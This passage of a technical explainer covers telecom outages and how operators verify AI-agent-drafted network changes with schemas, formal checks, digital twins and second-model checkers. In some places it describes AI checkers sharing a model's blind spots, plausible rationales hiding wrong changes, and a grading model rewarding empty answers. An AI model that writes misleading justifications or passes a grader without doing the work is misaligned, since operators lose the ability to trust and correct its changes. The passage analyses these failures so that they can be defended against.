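Optus told ABC News (*Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information*, 2024) that it had reconfigured its routers after the 2023 outage to handle the kind of change that had triggered it. The September 2025 outage began differently, with an upgrade of 18 firewalls that Nokia was carrying out for Optus. The blog post *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) discusses the findings of Kerry Schott's independent review, which Optus commissioned.

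The first 15 upgrades went well. For the sixteenth, the engineers isolated the firewall before working on it, which they had not done in the programme's six previous upgrades of that type. One engineer had doubts about the procedure and thought isolation would be safer. But the procedure they had chosen, written in 2022, did not include moving the traffic to another firewall first. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls, but not calls to 000, the Australian emergency number.

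Three Nokia engineers had reviewed the procedure without noticing the missing step. Optus had also given Nokia incorrect instructions (RNZ, 2025). As at Rogers, the company had rated the work low risk, according to TelSoc's *News and Events*.

Alerts went off at both Nokia and Optus during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers assumed the upgrade itself had caused theirs. Optus asked Nokia about its own, but nobody investigated further. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in some states. The Daily Aus' *Optus to adopt all recommendations from independent review* reports that Schott linked two deaths to the outage.

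An earlier repair may have made things worse. After some Google phones had trouble retrying failed emergency calls, Optus shortened the time such a call keeps trying to connect, from 600 seconds to 10. Other operators use 150 to 600 seconds. The review found no other significant difference in how emergency calls behaved on Optus and its competitors' networks. Optus has since gone back to 600 seconds.

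Schott blamed carelessness and a lack of discipline in following procedures. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers carried out the procedure exactly as written and approved, and that the review never found out why they had chosen it. This matters for anyone who wants to hand the work to software, because an agent that followed the instructions perfectly would also have isolated the firewall.

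### Telstra and Verizon: faults in software

The Telstra outage began when a software defect reset a server that supplies the exact time, and the wrong time spread to other parts of the network, according to IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Leaves Triple‑Zero Callers Stranded As PM Labels Failure 'Deeply Concerning'*. From what Telstra has said, a configuration change did not start it. Many systems depend on a shared clock, though it is easy to overlook. Trains also stopped, because the company that runs much of Australia's interstate rail network uses Telstra's 4G service to talk to drivers, according to The Straits Times' *Australia rail services resuming after Telstra outage*.

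Telstra declared services restored at 4 p.m. on 8 July, but five hours later it admitted that some calls, including emergency calls, were still failing. According to IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Update*, this second fault came from the same defect but needed a separate fix, which was not in place until 1:30 p.m. the next day. Someone who checked only whether most phones were back online would have closed the incident too early.

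Much less is known about the Verizon outage. Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by ‘Software Issue’* (2026) reports that the company blamed a "software issue" and said there was no sign of a cyberattack. SlashGear's *We Finally Know What Caused The Verizon Outage* reports that an analyst suspected a feature update had gone wrong, but this was a guess. Two weeks after the outage, the FCC asked the public for evidence by 16 March in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026). It does not seem to have published its conclusions yet.

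Verizon's statement cited a software issue, which could mean faulty AI-written code or nearly any other bug, so it is no evidence for the claim that AI wrote the code responsible. None of the stated causes of the other outages involves an AI agent. Investigators traced the errors at AT&T and Rogers to employees, and Schott traced the 2025 Optus outage to engineers at two companies.

### What an agent changes

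An agent can make far more changes than a team of engineers, so it may cause more failures even if its error rate is lower. Suppose engineers make 200 changes a day and get one in 200 wrong, which is one bad change a day. An agent that makes 20,000 changes a day and gets one in 2,000 wrong has a tenth of the engineers' error rate, but it makes ten bad changes a day.

The number of changes also makes the bad one harder to find. Rogers' engineers were delayed because they had several changes from one night to consider. An agent that makes 20,000 changes a day makes about 14 a minute. If an alarm goes off ten minutes after a bad change, engineers have about 140 changes to consider, and some of the later ones may have been attempts to correct the effects of the bad one.

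Agents are also more likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once. If 20 regional engineers read an instruction independently and each has a 5% chance of misreading it, one region gets it wrong on average, and the other 19 can help. If 20 agents with the same error rate run on the same model with the same prompt, then in the extreme case they either all get it right or all get it wrong. The average is still one region, but there is now a 5% chance that the mistake affects every region in the country.

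Real systems lie somewhere between these two cases. The same model can give different answers on different runs, and each region's agent would see different network data. People are not fully independent either, since all three reviewers at Nokia overlooked the same missing step. But an operator that uses the same model to write and review changes should expect it to miss some of the same problems in both roles.

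Wrong actions often come with good explanations. "Cleaning up the configuration" was a sensible reason to delete Rogers' filter, and upgrades often do set off false alarms. A language model can write a reason like this for every change, right or wrong. In the ORION tests, a grading model gave high marks to sensible-looking answers that had not created any policy. A well-written change record could also mislead an engineer woken at five in the morning. The engineer would be safer starting from the commands the agent sent and the measurements that followed.

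An agent may also be unavailable when the operator needs it most. If it reaches a hosted model or its tools through the operator's own core, a core failure cuts it off. Even with a separate connection, it would have had little time to prevent the initial collapse at AT&T or Rogers, which took two or three minutes.

### The case for automation

People made the mistakes at AT&T, Rogers and, in 2025, Optus, and many look like ones a program could catch, since it would run every check even at three in the morning. Software can block a configuration that has no recorded approval. AT&T has since adopted procedures that stop maintenance work until someone confirms the required peer review. At Rogers, a program could have calculated how many routes would reach the core once the filter was gone. At Optus, one could have prevented staff from isolating a firewall that was still carrying emergency calls,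 and compared failure rates state by state.

This is a strong argument for automatic checks but not as strong for agents, because every check in that list is ordinary code that could inspect an engineer's change as well as a language model's. Automation also contributed to two of these outages. An algorithm lowered the risk rating of Rogers' change, and an automatic protection disconnected AT&T's customers, though it may have prevented worse damage elsewhere. Xona Partners say Rogers' plan to automate part of its change process could reduce errors if the right audits are in place.

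These outages also don't show that people are less reliable than agents. People presumably still make most of the risky changes to core networks, so they would cause most of the failures even if agents were worse at the job. A fair comparison would compare failures per change for the same kind of change. T-Mobile's 30,000 antenna adjustments in one storm show that automation can work at that scale, but without knowing how many made reception worse, we can't tell whether it makes fewer mistakes than an engineer.

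## Checking a change before it goes live

The mistakes at Rogers and Optus were in the work plan before anyone touched the equipment, so a good enough check of the plan could have caught them. Operators can check a language model's draft in the same way, and it makes sense to run the quickest checks first. The usual order is to check the change's format, values and meaning, then whether it matches the request, whether the network keeps the properties it must always have, and what effect the change is likely to have, using a simulation.

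Suppose the model makes one mistake with the stadium request (the details are invented). The operator's records list the stadium's eight cells as group 12 and the eight cells around a hospital as group 21, and the model writes 21. The rest of the draft correctly gives emergency video a minimum share of 30% from 17:00 to 23:00 on match day. If this draft goes live, the stadium cameras stay at their old 10%, and the cells around the hospital guarantee capacity for cameras that are at the stadium.

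### Format and permitted values

A format check compares the draft with a schema, which lists the fields a policy must have and the type of value each one takes. It runs in milliseconds and catches missing fields, or words where a number belongs. If the model already uses constrained output, the check finds few errors.

Most wrong configurations still have the right format. In Veronese and colleagues' slice tests, Llama3 7B never produced a wrong structure, but its configuration didn't match the request in 24.7% of cases, and it chose the wrong operation in another 4.7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash never got the structure wrong either. Qwen3 32B gave wrong results in 3.0% of cases, including 0.4% where the structure was wrong. A format check would therefore have stopped roughly one in eight of Qwen's wrong results and none of the other two models'.

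The schema also has to match the equipment. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) describes a chatbot that wrote commands for Cisco's IOS XE operating system when the router ran IOS XR, another Cisco system that structures its commands differently. The chatbot also often made mistakes with devices whose manuals aren't public. A general check of the text could accept such commands, but a parser for the actual device would reject any it couldn't parse.

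Limits on values work like the action bounds in AgentRAN's prompts, except that separate code enforces them. An operator might allow the emergency slice a minimum share of up to 50%, in at most 20 cells, for at most 12 hours. This check also takes almost no time. It would catch a share of 300%, or an edited template that covers 4,000 cells, but not a permitted value in the wrong place. The hospital draft passes both checks because group 21 exists, it has only eight cells, and a 30% share is allowed.

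### Rules on meaning

A draft can have every field filled in with a permitted value and still make no sense. TM Forum's intent vocabulary is an ontology, which defines the kinds of thing an intent may mention and how they may relate. An intent in this format consists of three-part statements, such as "this expectation, has target, the video service". SHACL, a standard from the web standards body W3C, is a language for writing rules about such statements. A rule might require the value after "at least" to be a quantity.

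In *TIO-SHACL*, Martins, Mokrushin and Orlic (2026) of Ericsson wrote rules for the whole TM Forum vocabulary. In one example, a model writes "taget" instead of "target". The file remains valid, because the format allows anyone to introduce new words, but the intent no longer applies to anything. The rules catch this by flagging any term that is labelled as TM Forum's but isn't in the vocabulary. In another example, an intent requires a throughput of at least 320 kbit/s, but no statement declares throughput to be a metric. The checker can't confirm that the comparison is between two quantities, so it reports an error.

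The checks gave the expected result on all 133 test files, of which 67 were valid and 66 faulty. The researchers had refined the rules on these same files, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new files would be. One of the three rule engines rejected valid files until the researchers added declarations to 36 of the files. Checks took 1.0 to 4.3 seconds on average, depending on the engine, which is fast enough for the management layer but too slow for the near-real-time controller.

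*Intent-Driven 6G Service Orchestration* (Martins, Mokrushin and colleagues, 2026), a second Ericsson study, adds a feasibility check. Its system first applies the SHACL rules. If the model's output fails, the model receives the error report and tries again, up to five times. Ordinary code then compares the requirements with a catalogue of what each service can deliver. A request for cloud gaming with at most 10 ms of delay fits a service that offers 5 to 10 ms, but not one that offers 50 to 100 ms. If nothing fits, the system rejects the request. The whole process, from free text to result, took 16.4 seconds on average.

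In tests with six GPT models, the system rejected every impossible request written in plain language. But each model received each request five times, so the 90 runs must have covered only three different requests.

A feasibility check can also miss omitted requirements, because leaving one out makes a draft easier to satisfy. The researchers wrote some requests that mentioned measures missing from the catalogue, such as frame rate. GPT-5's drafts for these requests passed the feasibility check 95% of the time but captured only 75% of the requirements. The model sometimes dropped "ultra-low latency" along with the frame rate next to it. Similarly, a stadium intent with no limit on harm to other users would be more likely to pass than one with a limit.

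The hospital draft also passes this check because the cells it names exist, the slice exists in them, and the area probably has more spare capacity than a full stadium.

### Agreement with the request

The next check compares the draft with the operator's request. If the request names a place, ordinary code can do this in milliseconds. It looks up the word "stadium" in the site register, finds group 12, and stops the change because the draft has group 21. The earlier checks couldn't catch this error because they used only the draft. The lookup fails if the operator uses a nickname that isn't in the register, or if the register is wrong.

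Another way to check a change is to ask the user to confirm it. *Leveraging generative AI for intent-based networking operations in network slices* (Adanza, Gifre and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot in which a language model first checks what the user has typed. A keyword search then looks for words such as "origin" and "destination" in the description of the locations, and the user confirms the result before the system deploys it. The keywords show that the user gave a location, but not that the system recorded the right one. The paper reports a factual accuracy of 93%, so the user still has to catch some errors.

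Users will find more errors if the system presents the draft well. They could easily approve "Group 21, 30%, 17:00 to 23:00" without noticing that the group is wrong. A map of the eight cells around the hospital, next to the words "stadium cells" from the request, would make the error obvious. The map and the place name should come from the register, because if the model writes the summary itself, it may well repeat its mistake and describe group 21 as the stadium.

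### Properties that must always hold

Formal verification proves a statement for every case in a mathematical model of the network, whereas testing tries only particular cases. The best-developed tools deal with internet routing. One of them, Batfish, translates the routers' configuration files into logical statements and uses these to work out how the routers would forward traffic, according to *Proposal of an Automatic Verification Method for Network Configuration Model* (2025). It can then check, for example, whether every destination is reachable. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) distinguishes checking how a network forwards traffic now from checking how it would under a given configuration. Only the second check can stop a bad change before it goes live.

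*Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) replays an incident at a large internet provider that shows the advantage of checking every case. Engineers had set up a new router to announce a block of addresses, but it had no routes to some of those addresses. The core split its traffic between this router and another, so half of the connections failed. A test of a single connection would have passed half the time.

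Some properties of a radio network are exact enough for software to prove. For instance, the minimum shares in a cell must never add up to more than 100%. If the other slices have 60% between them, the emergency slice can have 30% but not 50%. Software can confirm this for every cell and every combination of changes planned for the evening. It can't prove that each camera will get 5 Mbit/s, because that depends on walls and crowds as well as settings.

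A proof is also reliable only if it rests on an accurate model of the equipment. Auge and colleagues had to extend Batfish to cover several routing features they needed. Checking a change on their 25-router copy of the provider's network took six to seven minutes, with verification tools taking just over half of that time.

The hospital draft passes the check on shares because the shares in group 21 still add up. A property written for this request would stop it: "emergency video has at least 30% in every stadium cell from 17:00 to 23:00". Somebody has to derive that property from the request, because if the model derives it from its own draft, the property will be about group 21 and the proof will succeed. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* tests model-written repairs against properties extracted automatically from a reference network. These properties protect what already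 worked, but they can't include anything the operator is requesting for the first time.

### Trying the change in a digital twin

A digital twin is a model of a particular network, kept up to date with that network's data. In *Network Digital Twin for 6G and Beyond* (2025), agents would try their proposed settings in the twin, software would compare the resulting KPIs with the service requirements, and only the changes that pass would reach the real radios. A twin can reveal effects that no rule covers, such as overload in neighbouring cells when an agent switches one off. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) suggests also testing changes under rare conditions, including sudden crowds and several cells failing together.

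*Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025) points out that simulation needs a lot of computing and can't offer the guarantees of formal verification. The twin in *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) took about 123 seconds to simulate 8 seconds of a network with four cells and six phones. By the paper's formula, eight cells with 64 phones would take about five and a half minutes per simulated second. If the formula held far beyond the sizes measured, one second of a stadium with 20,000 phones would take about 22 hours. An operator would need a simpler model, perhaps one that treats each block of seats as a single user.

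Zhang and colleagues use a pre-trained model to predict the result of each action, so the system can check an action in microseconds without running the simulator every time. The system uses the errors in its recent predictions to turn each new prediction into a range that should contain the true result, say, 90% of the time. It approves an action only if every result in the range is acceptable.

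The researchers tested this on radio hardware by weakening the signal in steps while requiring a throughput of at least 30 Mbit/s. The system approved steps of up to 30 decibels and refused those of 35 and 40. When the researchers ran the refused steps anyway, throughput fell below the minimum at 40 decibels but stayed just above it at 35, so the 35-decibel refusal was unnecessary.

In the worst simulated scenario with changing conditions, the system wrongly approved an action in 0.16% of decisions, with a permitted error rate of 5%. This figure is so low partly because the system refuses so many actions. Even at the loosest setting, with a permitted rate of 30%, it approved only 47% of the safe actions. Of all the actions it approved at that setting, 7.7% were unsafe.

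Whether a twin stops the hospital draft depends on where it places the simulated cameras. If the software puts them wherever the policy gives priority, they appear near the hospital, each gets its 5 Mbit/s, and the draft passes. If it takes their positions from the event calendar, they appear in the stadium, where the guaranteed share is still 10%. With all twelve in one 150 Mbit/s cell, they would be guaranteed only 15 of the 60 Mbit/s they need, and the twin would show the shortfall.

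### How a twin goes wrong

A twin that relies on old data may no longer match the network. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) simulates this problem by running the "live" network and its twin in the same software, but giving the twin a wrong value for the neighbouring cells' transmit power. The larger the error, the less the twin resembles the network. In practice, an energy-saving application might have changed the neighbours' power since the twin's last update. If the twin models too little interference, it could show a stadium cell carrying 150 Mbit/s when it can really carry 100 Mbit/s, so the cameras would appear to need 40% of the cell instead of 60%.

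*Missing user behaviour.* When a goal is scored at a match, thousands of people may upload video of it within a few seconds, and a twin with steady average traffic won't reproduce that surge. When Zhang and colleagues simulated bursts of traffic, the ranges that should have contained the true result 90% of the time did so only 85% of the time. They attributed this to runs too short for the system to adapt, and the surge after a goal also leaves little time to adapt.

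*Untested vendor features.* Zhang and colleagues also tested a release of OpenAirInterface, an open-source base station, in which every control function they examined reported success without passing the command to the scheduler. A digital twin built to the specification would have shown the new share taking effect while the real cell kept the old one. The srsRAN project's base station applied the commands exactly, but connecting it to the same controller and to real radio hardware exposed seven defects. One crashed the controller and disconnected every base station. Another turned a confirmation into a refusal, so the sender received a refusal for a change that had taken effect. Five of the seven can't occur when the same developers build both ends, so a test with one supplier's equipment would miss them.

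*Agentic AI-RAN* proposes that if the twin drifts too far from the network, agents carry on without it under more conservative limits. That suits a controller that has to keep running, but for a planned change such as the stadium's, the operator can usually wait until the twin is up to date.

### Measuring the twin's error

The only way to know how far to trust a twin is to compare it with the live network. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) sets out a procedure in five steps:

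1. Choose the measurements that matter and an acceptable error for each.
2. Run the same test on the network and the twin at the same time.
3. Decide before collecting any data which runs will count as failed.
4. Log every command and its raw output.
5. Compare the full spread of results, and report whether each error is acceptable.

The spread matters because a twin can get the average camera right and still miss the one behind a concrete wall.

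Zhang and colleagues tested their twin on seven sizes of network. Correcting it with live measurements reduced its median error from 14.4–34.9% to 2.7–6.5%. If a twin predicts 6 Mbit/s per camera, an error of 6.5% means the real figure is roughly between 5.6 and 6.4, which is above the target of 5. With an error of 34.9%, the real figure could be anywhere from 3.9 to 8.1, so it might fall below the target. These errors are medians, so individual predictions can be further off.

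A twin can also match today's measurements for the wrong reasons. When Zhang and colleagues tuned their twin to fit the data, only about four of its eleven numerical settings moved towards their true values, and the others moved away. The errors from two wrong settings may cancel out today but not once the change is live. Replaying past changes is a better test. Before the match, the operator could check whether the twin correctly predicts what happened the last time someone raised the slice's share with the stadium full.

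One agent's success on a real network doesn't validate the digital twin it was trained in, though. *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 twins of varying quality, built from 36 hours of testbed data. The researchers trained an agent in each twin and then ran all 100 agents on the testbed. Agents from the twins that best matched the testbed for the task performed reliably well, but some agents from poor twins also did well by coincidence.

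### A second language model as the checker

A second language model can read the request and the draft and judge whether they match. It understands nicknames that a lookup would miss, and may notice problems that no rule covers.

Aether provides the closest measured evidence. Its agents, all running on GPT-4o, assess a change, plan the tests, run them with tools such as Batfish and interpret the results. Across eight kinds of network change, from firewall updates to router maintenance, they blocked 94% of the faulty changes and took 223 seconds on average. They did worst on router maintenance with a hidden fault in the backup path, where they blocked only 60%. In replays of two past incidents, they blocked the faulty change every time.

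Only 64% of the changes Aether blocked were faulty. The test had equal numbers of faulty and good changes, so Aether must have blocked roughly half of the good ones.

In one of the two incidents, a quarter of the agents' test plans left out the check that traffic could still get from end to end. Most false alarms in the replays came from the agent that queries the network database, which wrote faulty queries or misread the results. The dedicated verification tools did much better. An operator could therefore give the model a fixed list of tests that it may add to but not shorten, and use a dedicated tool to judge the results wherever one exists.

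The 94% doesn't measure how well a model would check its own drafts, because a network expert prepared the faulty changes, with some help from AI. A model checking its own hospital draft, with the same records in its prompt, could easily mistake group 21 for the stadium again. Auge and colleagues didn't measure how often two models make the same mistake. An operator can find out by giving both models a few hundred requests with known answers and counting the errors they share.

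The field-by-field comparison that can reveal an ambiguous request also works for checking a change, as long as the checker writes its own version without seeing the draft. A plausible draft could influence what the checker writes.

### How many errors get through

In this invented example, an operator receives 1,000 requests a day and the model gets 4% of them wrong, which is 40 errors. A check that catches 90% of those errors leaves 4. A second check that catches 90% of the remaining errors leaves 0.4 a day, or about two every five days.

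Now suppose that half of the 40 errors are misreadings that the checker shares. It catches none of those 20 and 90% of the other 20, so

20 + 2 = 22

errors get through.

| Checks | Errors left per day |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40 |
| One independent check that catches 90% | 4 |
| Two independent checks that each catch 90% | 0.4 |
| One checker that shares half of the errors | 22 |
| Two such checkers, with the same blind spot | 20.2 |
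| One such checker and an independent check that catches only 50% | 11 |

At least 20 errors a day get through no matter how many checkers with that blind spot the operator adds. A mediocre check that fails for different reasons catches far more of those errors, so the independence of the checks matters more than their number.

Checks can rely on the same bad data, just as they can rely on the same model. If someone has swapped groups 12 and 21 in the site register, the lookup will accept the hospital draft, the map will label the wrong cells as the stadium, and a twin built on that register will put the cameras in the wrong place. Catching the error requires a source that doesn't depend on the register, such as traffic records from the last match, which will show a large peak at kick-off in the real stadium cells.

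Every added check also stops some good changes. At roughly Aether's rates, checking the operator's 1,000 requests would correctly block about 38 errors and raise around 500 false alarms a day. Anyone who had to review every blocked change would probably start approving them without looking.

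## Keeping several controllers from working against each other

A change can pass every check and still do harm because another application is changing the same cells. In an invented example, cells A and B cover the same stand on different carriers, with A 90% full and B 20% full. A load-balancing application lowers a handover margin so that phones start moving from A to B. An energy-saving application then switches B off because B has been nearly empty, on average, for the past 15 minutes. The phones return to A, which overloads, so the energy-saving application switches B back on. But B's 15-minute average is still low, so the application soon switches it off again.

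Both applications are working as designed, and a check of either change alone would probably find nothing wrong.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a *direct* conflict, two applications make incompatible requests for the same setting. If the load balancer could also order B to stay on, both applications would be setting B's on/off state. Software can detect direct conflicts from the requests alone by grouping them by cell and setting.

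The conflict in the stand is *indirect*. One application sets a handover margin and the other sets an on/off state, but both settings change the load on A. To detect such a conflict, software needs a record of which settings affect which KPIs.

In an *implicit* conflict, the harm comes from a side effect that nobody modelled. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports one on a laboratory cell at the University of Bristol. One application held a modem's speed at 2 Mbit/s by adjusting its quota of PRBs every three seconds. A second was supposed to cap how densely the cell packs data into each block, at level 4 on the standard scale. The catalogue showed no overlap between the two, but the level stayed at 9 because both applications wrote to the same control object in the base station, and the first erased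 the cap each time it refreshed its quota.

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) says that the O-RAN specification does not clearly distinguish indirect from implicit conflicts. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, distinguish the two by what the controller has on record. By their definition, the conflict in the stand would be implicit if nobody had recorded that switching off B affects the load on A, and indirect once somebody had.

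### When the corrections add up

Controllers can clash even when they have the same goal. Suppose that two vendors' load balancers both detect that cell A is 10 points above its target load, and each moves enough users to cell B to cut A's load by 10 points. A is now 10 points below its target, so each moves 10 points of load back, and the cycle repeats.

In general, if N controllers each correct a share g of the same error at the same time, then

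new error = (1 − N × g) × old error.

The error shrinks only if the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so g must be below 2/N. If two controllers each correct the whole error, that number is 1 − 2 = −1, and the error changes sign at every step but stays the same size. With three, the number is −2, so an error of 10 becomes −20, then 40, and keeps growing until some limit stops it.

A controller that corrects 60% of the error at each step works well alone, leaving 40% after the first step. Three such controllers acting on the same error multiply it by −0.8 at each step, so it still settles, but slowly. With a fourth, the factor becomes −1.4 and the swings grow. An operator could therefore test an application alone, find it stable, and still run into trouble when adding it to a network that already runs three of the same kind.

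Delay makes this worse. If every controller acts on a measurement that is one step old, then

new error = current error − N × g × previous error.

If two controllers each correct half of the measured error, they remove it in one step when their measurements are current. When the measurements are one step old, an error that has been 10 for two steps drops to 0, but both controllers then react to the earlier 10 and together subtract another 10. The error then cycles through −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, 0 indefinitely.

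| Age of the measurement | N × g must be below | Largest share each, 2 controllers | Largest share each, 4 controllers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 step | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 steps | 0.62 | 31% | 15% |
| 3 steps | 0.45 | 22% | 11% |

The slower a language model is, the older its data is by the time it answers. The slowest model that Li and colleagues timed in the RANIntent study typically took 2.35 s, so if other controllers act every second, they will have changed the network twice before it answers.

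### Two agents sharing one pool of blocks

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, deliberately produced a clash of this kind between two agents that cannot detect each other. The first keeps a slice's delay low by requesting a larger quota of PRBs when the delay is too high. The second saves energy by lowering a cap on the total number of PRBs when too many are idle. A larger quota leaves more PRBs idle, so the second agent lowers the cap, which raises the delay and leads the first agent to request a still larger quota.

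Both agents followed simple rules and used no language model, so that the researchers could attribute any problems to the interaction between them. The test ran on real 5G software with a simulated radio, 51 physical resource blocks and two phones, and put the cell through two bursts of load. During the second burst, the cap moved again in three of five repetitions, by 2, 2 and 6 blocks, but it never did so when either agent ran alone. This is good evidence of a conflict, though the conflict was milder than the endless oscillation that the paper's theory predicts under its assumptions.

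The remedy was a small arbiter between the agents and the base station. It rejects any change that would push the quotas above the cap or the protected slice below a minimum quota. It also rejects changes that are too small to matter or that come too soon after the last change to the same setting. The wait between changes must be longer than the delay in the loop, so that each decision uses data that reflect the previous change. If proposals conflict, the arbiter gives priority to restoring a service guarantee, then to throughput, then to energy.

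The arbiter reduced swings in the shared settings (the quotas and the cap) from 8.4 blocks to 0.4, and starvation of the other slice's throughput from 40–55% to 0.3%. The protected slice met its delay limit no more often than before, so the arbiter would not have helped emergency video on that slice meet its limit.

Natanzi and Tang also outline a proof that the arbitrated system settles. The proof assumes that no accepted change makes a more important goal worse. But the arbiter checks the slice's minimum quota, not its delay, so the guarantee seems to depend on that minimum being high enough.

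Waiting also slows down adjustments. Suppose measurements take 60 seconds to arrive and the arbiter enforces a 70-second wait between changes. Raising the emergency slice's share from 10% to 30% in steps of 5 points then takes four changes with three waits, or three and a half minutes. An operator might reasonably exempt emergency increases from the wait, but then has to make sure only one controller can order them.

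### Priorities, owners and graphs

With fixed priorities, the operator ranks the applications, and the higher-ranked one wins every conflict. This rule is fast and predictable, but it overrides the lower-ranked application even when that is unnecessary.

Wadud and colleagues tried to avoid intervening needlessly. In their example, a coverage application requests 1 decibel more transmit power while an energy-saving application requests 1 decibel less. The two cancel out, so the signal should stay as it is. The operator requires at least −95 dBm for the worst-served phone, and past predictions have rarely been off by more than 3.36 decibels. If the signal is now −90 dBm, it should stay above the minimum even if the prediction is off by that much, so they let both requests through. At −102 dBm they block the power cut. At −95 dBm the outcome is uncertain, so they delay the cut until the next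 measurement, and repeat this up to a fixed number of times. After that they allow as much of the cut as is safe, which at −92.5 dBm would be 14% of it.

In a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 devices, this rule made 30% fewer unnecessary interventions than fixed priority, with about the same energy efficiency. That efficiency was only 2.6% higher than with no intervention at all. The safety margin also assumes that future prediction errors will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when traffic is unusual, such as during a large stadium event.

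Giving each setting a single owner rules out direct conflicts. It doesn't solve the problem at the stand, where the handover margin and the on/off state could each have had one owner and still conflicted. It was also not enough in the Bristol laboratory, where each application officially controlled its own setting, because ownership has to cover whatever object the software actually writes to.

A dependency graph helps with indirect conflicts by linking each application to the settings it changes, and each setting to the KPIs it affects. In the stand example, the lines from both applications would meet at the load on A. Engineers can draw the graph by hand or build it from data. The tool PACIFISTA runs applications in a sandbox and measures how severely they would conflict. GRAPHICA learns the graph and predicts which application is the root cause of a conflict, according to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware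 Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*.

The graph has to be kept up to date, and the work grows quickly with the number of applications. Seventeen applications form 136 pairs but 131,071 combinations, and some effects appear only in combination. The operator must also choose how much predicted conflict to accept. When the Bristol researchers adapted PACIFISTA to their own benchmark of ten cases, a strict threshold kept six cases within their limits but rejected every new request. A looser threshold accepted one request but kept only one case within its limits.

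### One calculation for all the requests

Software can calculate the settings that best serve all the requests, instead of choosing one request over the others. In *xTRUCE* (2026), Xia, Hu and colleagues have each application submit targets, such as a data rate or an energy cap, rather than settings. Their software never relaxes physical limits or the operator's fixed rules. Within those limits, it first minimizes the shortfall in the most important class of targets, then in the next class, without increasing the shortfall in the first.

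The researchers simulated four cells with 20 users and deliberately corrupted the applications' requests. Three protected users had a guaranteed 2 Mbit/s, and the tests included only radio conditions in which that rate was achievable. The software met the guarantee every time. A simpler method, which scaled the requests back until they were physically possible, left at least one protected user below 2 Mbit/s in 65% to 92% of rounds.

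Less important users get worse service as a result. When the researchers raised the ordinary users' target to 24 Mbit/s, those users fell 21.7 Mbit/s short of it, while the protected users lost almost nothing. The calculation also requires a model of how each setting affects each KPI, so it can't guard against an implicit conflict.

The calculation can also be too slow. With 30 users, it missed its one-second deadline or failed to produce a verified new answer in 29% of rounds, and the system fell back on another action it had already verified. In an over-the-air test with four modems and a 0.1-second deadline, 10.7% of calculations were late. A stadium cell with hundreds of phones would need a coarser calculation, such as one share per slice.

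### Letting language models choose the applications

The Bristol researchers use language models earlier, to choose which applications should run together. Their first study, *Multi-Agentic AI for Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (Li, Wu and Simeonidou, 2026), tested how often such a system finds a set without conflicts. One GPT-5 agent lists possible conflicts, a second picks from 14 applications to meet up to seven intents, and a third corrects the result.

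The system found the right set in all four test scenarios, within six attempts. A single agent also succeeded in all four, but in one scenario it needed 49 attempts while the full system needed two. Accepting requests in order of arrival, and skipping any that clashed with one already accepted, did badly in the three harder scenarios.

These results are weak evidence of how the system would perform on a live network. The system kept trying, for up to 50 attempts, until its answer matched one the researchers had prepared. An operator would have no such answer to compare with. Four successes in four scenarios are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. The tests did not involve a radio network, even a simulated one.

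The second study is much better. It measures KPIs for two minutes in a simulated network with 300 devices, and includes requests that are impossible to meet. If a KPI misses its limit, one agent looks for the cause and another revises the choice, for at most ten attempts. In five runs of ten cases with the open model GPT-OSS 120B, an average of 9.0 cases per run ended with all accepted and existing requests within their limits, and the system accepted an average of 15.4 new requests per run. By a count of the published cases, 29 new requests were submitted, and 23 were feasible on their own, though not necessarily together.

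Li and colleagues report that this is over 15 times the number of requests accepted with earlier methods. But those methods had one attempt each and no feedback, while the agents averaged 2.16 attempts. In a live network, users would also experience the failed attempts, roughly one per case.

On the laboratory cell, the system correctly identified why the cap on packing density had no effect. It tried a different application, which also failed, and then rejected the request. The modem's existing 2 Mbit/s limit stayed in force throughout. The lasting fix is probably a few lines of code that stop one application from overwriting the other's field. The system can't make that fix by choosing a different application.

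### Agents that bargain with each other

In a hierarchy such as AgentRAN's, a manager can settle disputes between agents. Agents from different vendors may have no common manager, so some researchers let them negotiate in ordinary language. In an example from *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025), one agent wants to save energy by using less bandwidth, and another manages the computers at the network's edge. They exchange offers for up to eight rounds. In one round an agent fails to produce a valid message, but the two still reach an agreement that cuts energy use by 25%.

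Conventional software often ensures that what the agents agree on is feasible. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), agents for two network slices negotiate over bandwidth and computing power. The language model only makes a counter-offer, and a conventional control algorithm then searches near it for a feasible split. In *Agoran* (2025), an optimiser prepares three good offers and the agents agree on one. Reaching agreement takes 5.2 s with a model of 8 billion parameters and 1.3 s with one of 1 billion. A bad negotiator in such a system may choose a less suitable offer, but every offer it can choose is feasible.

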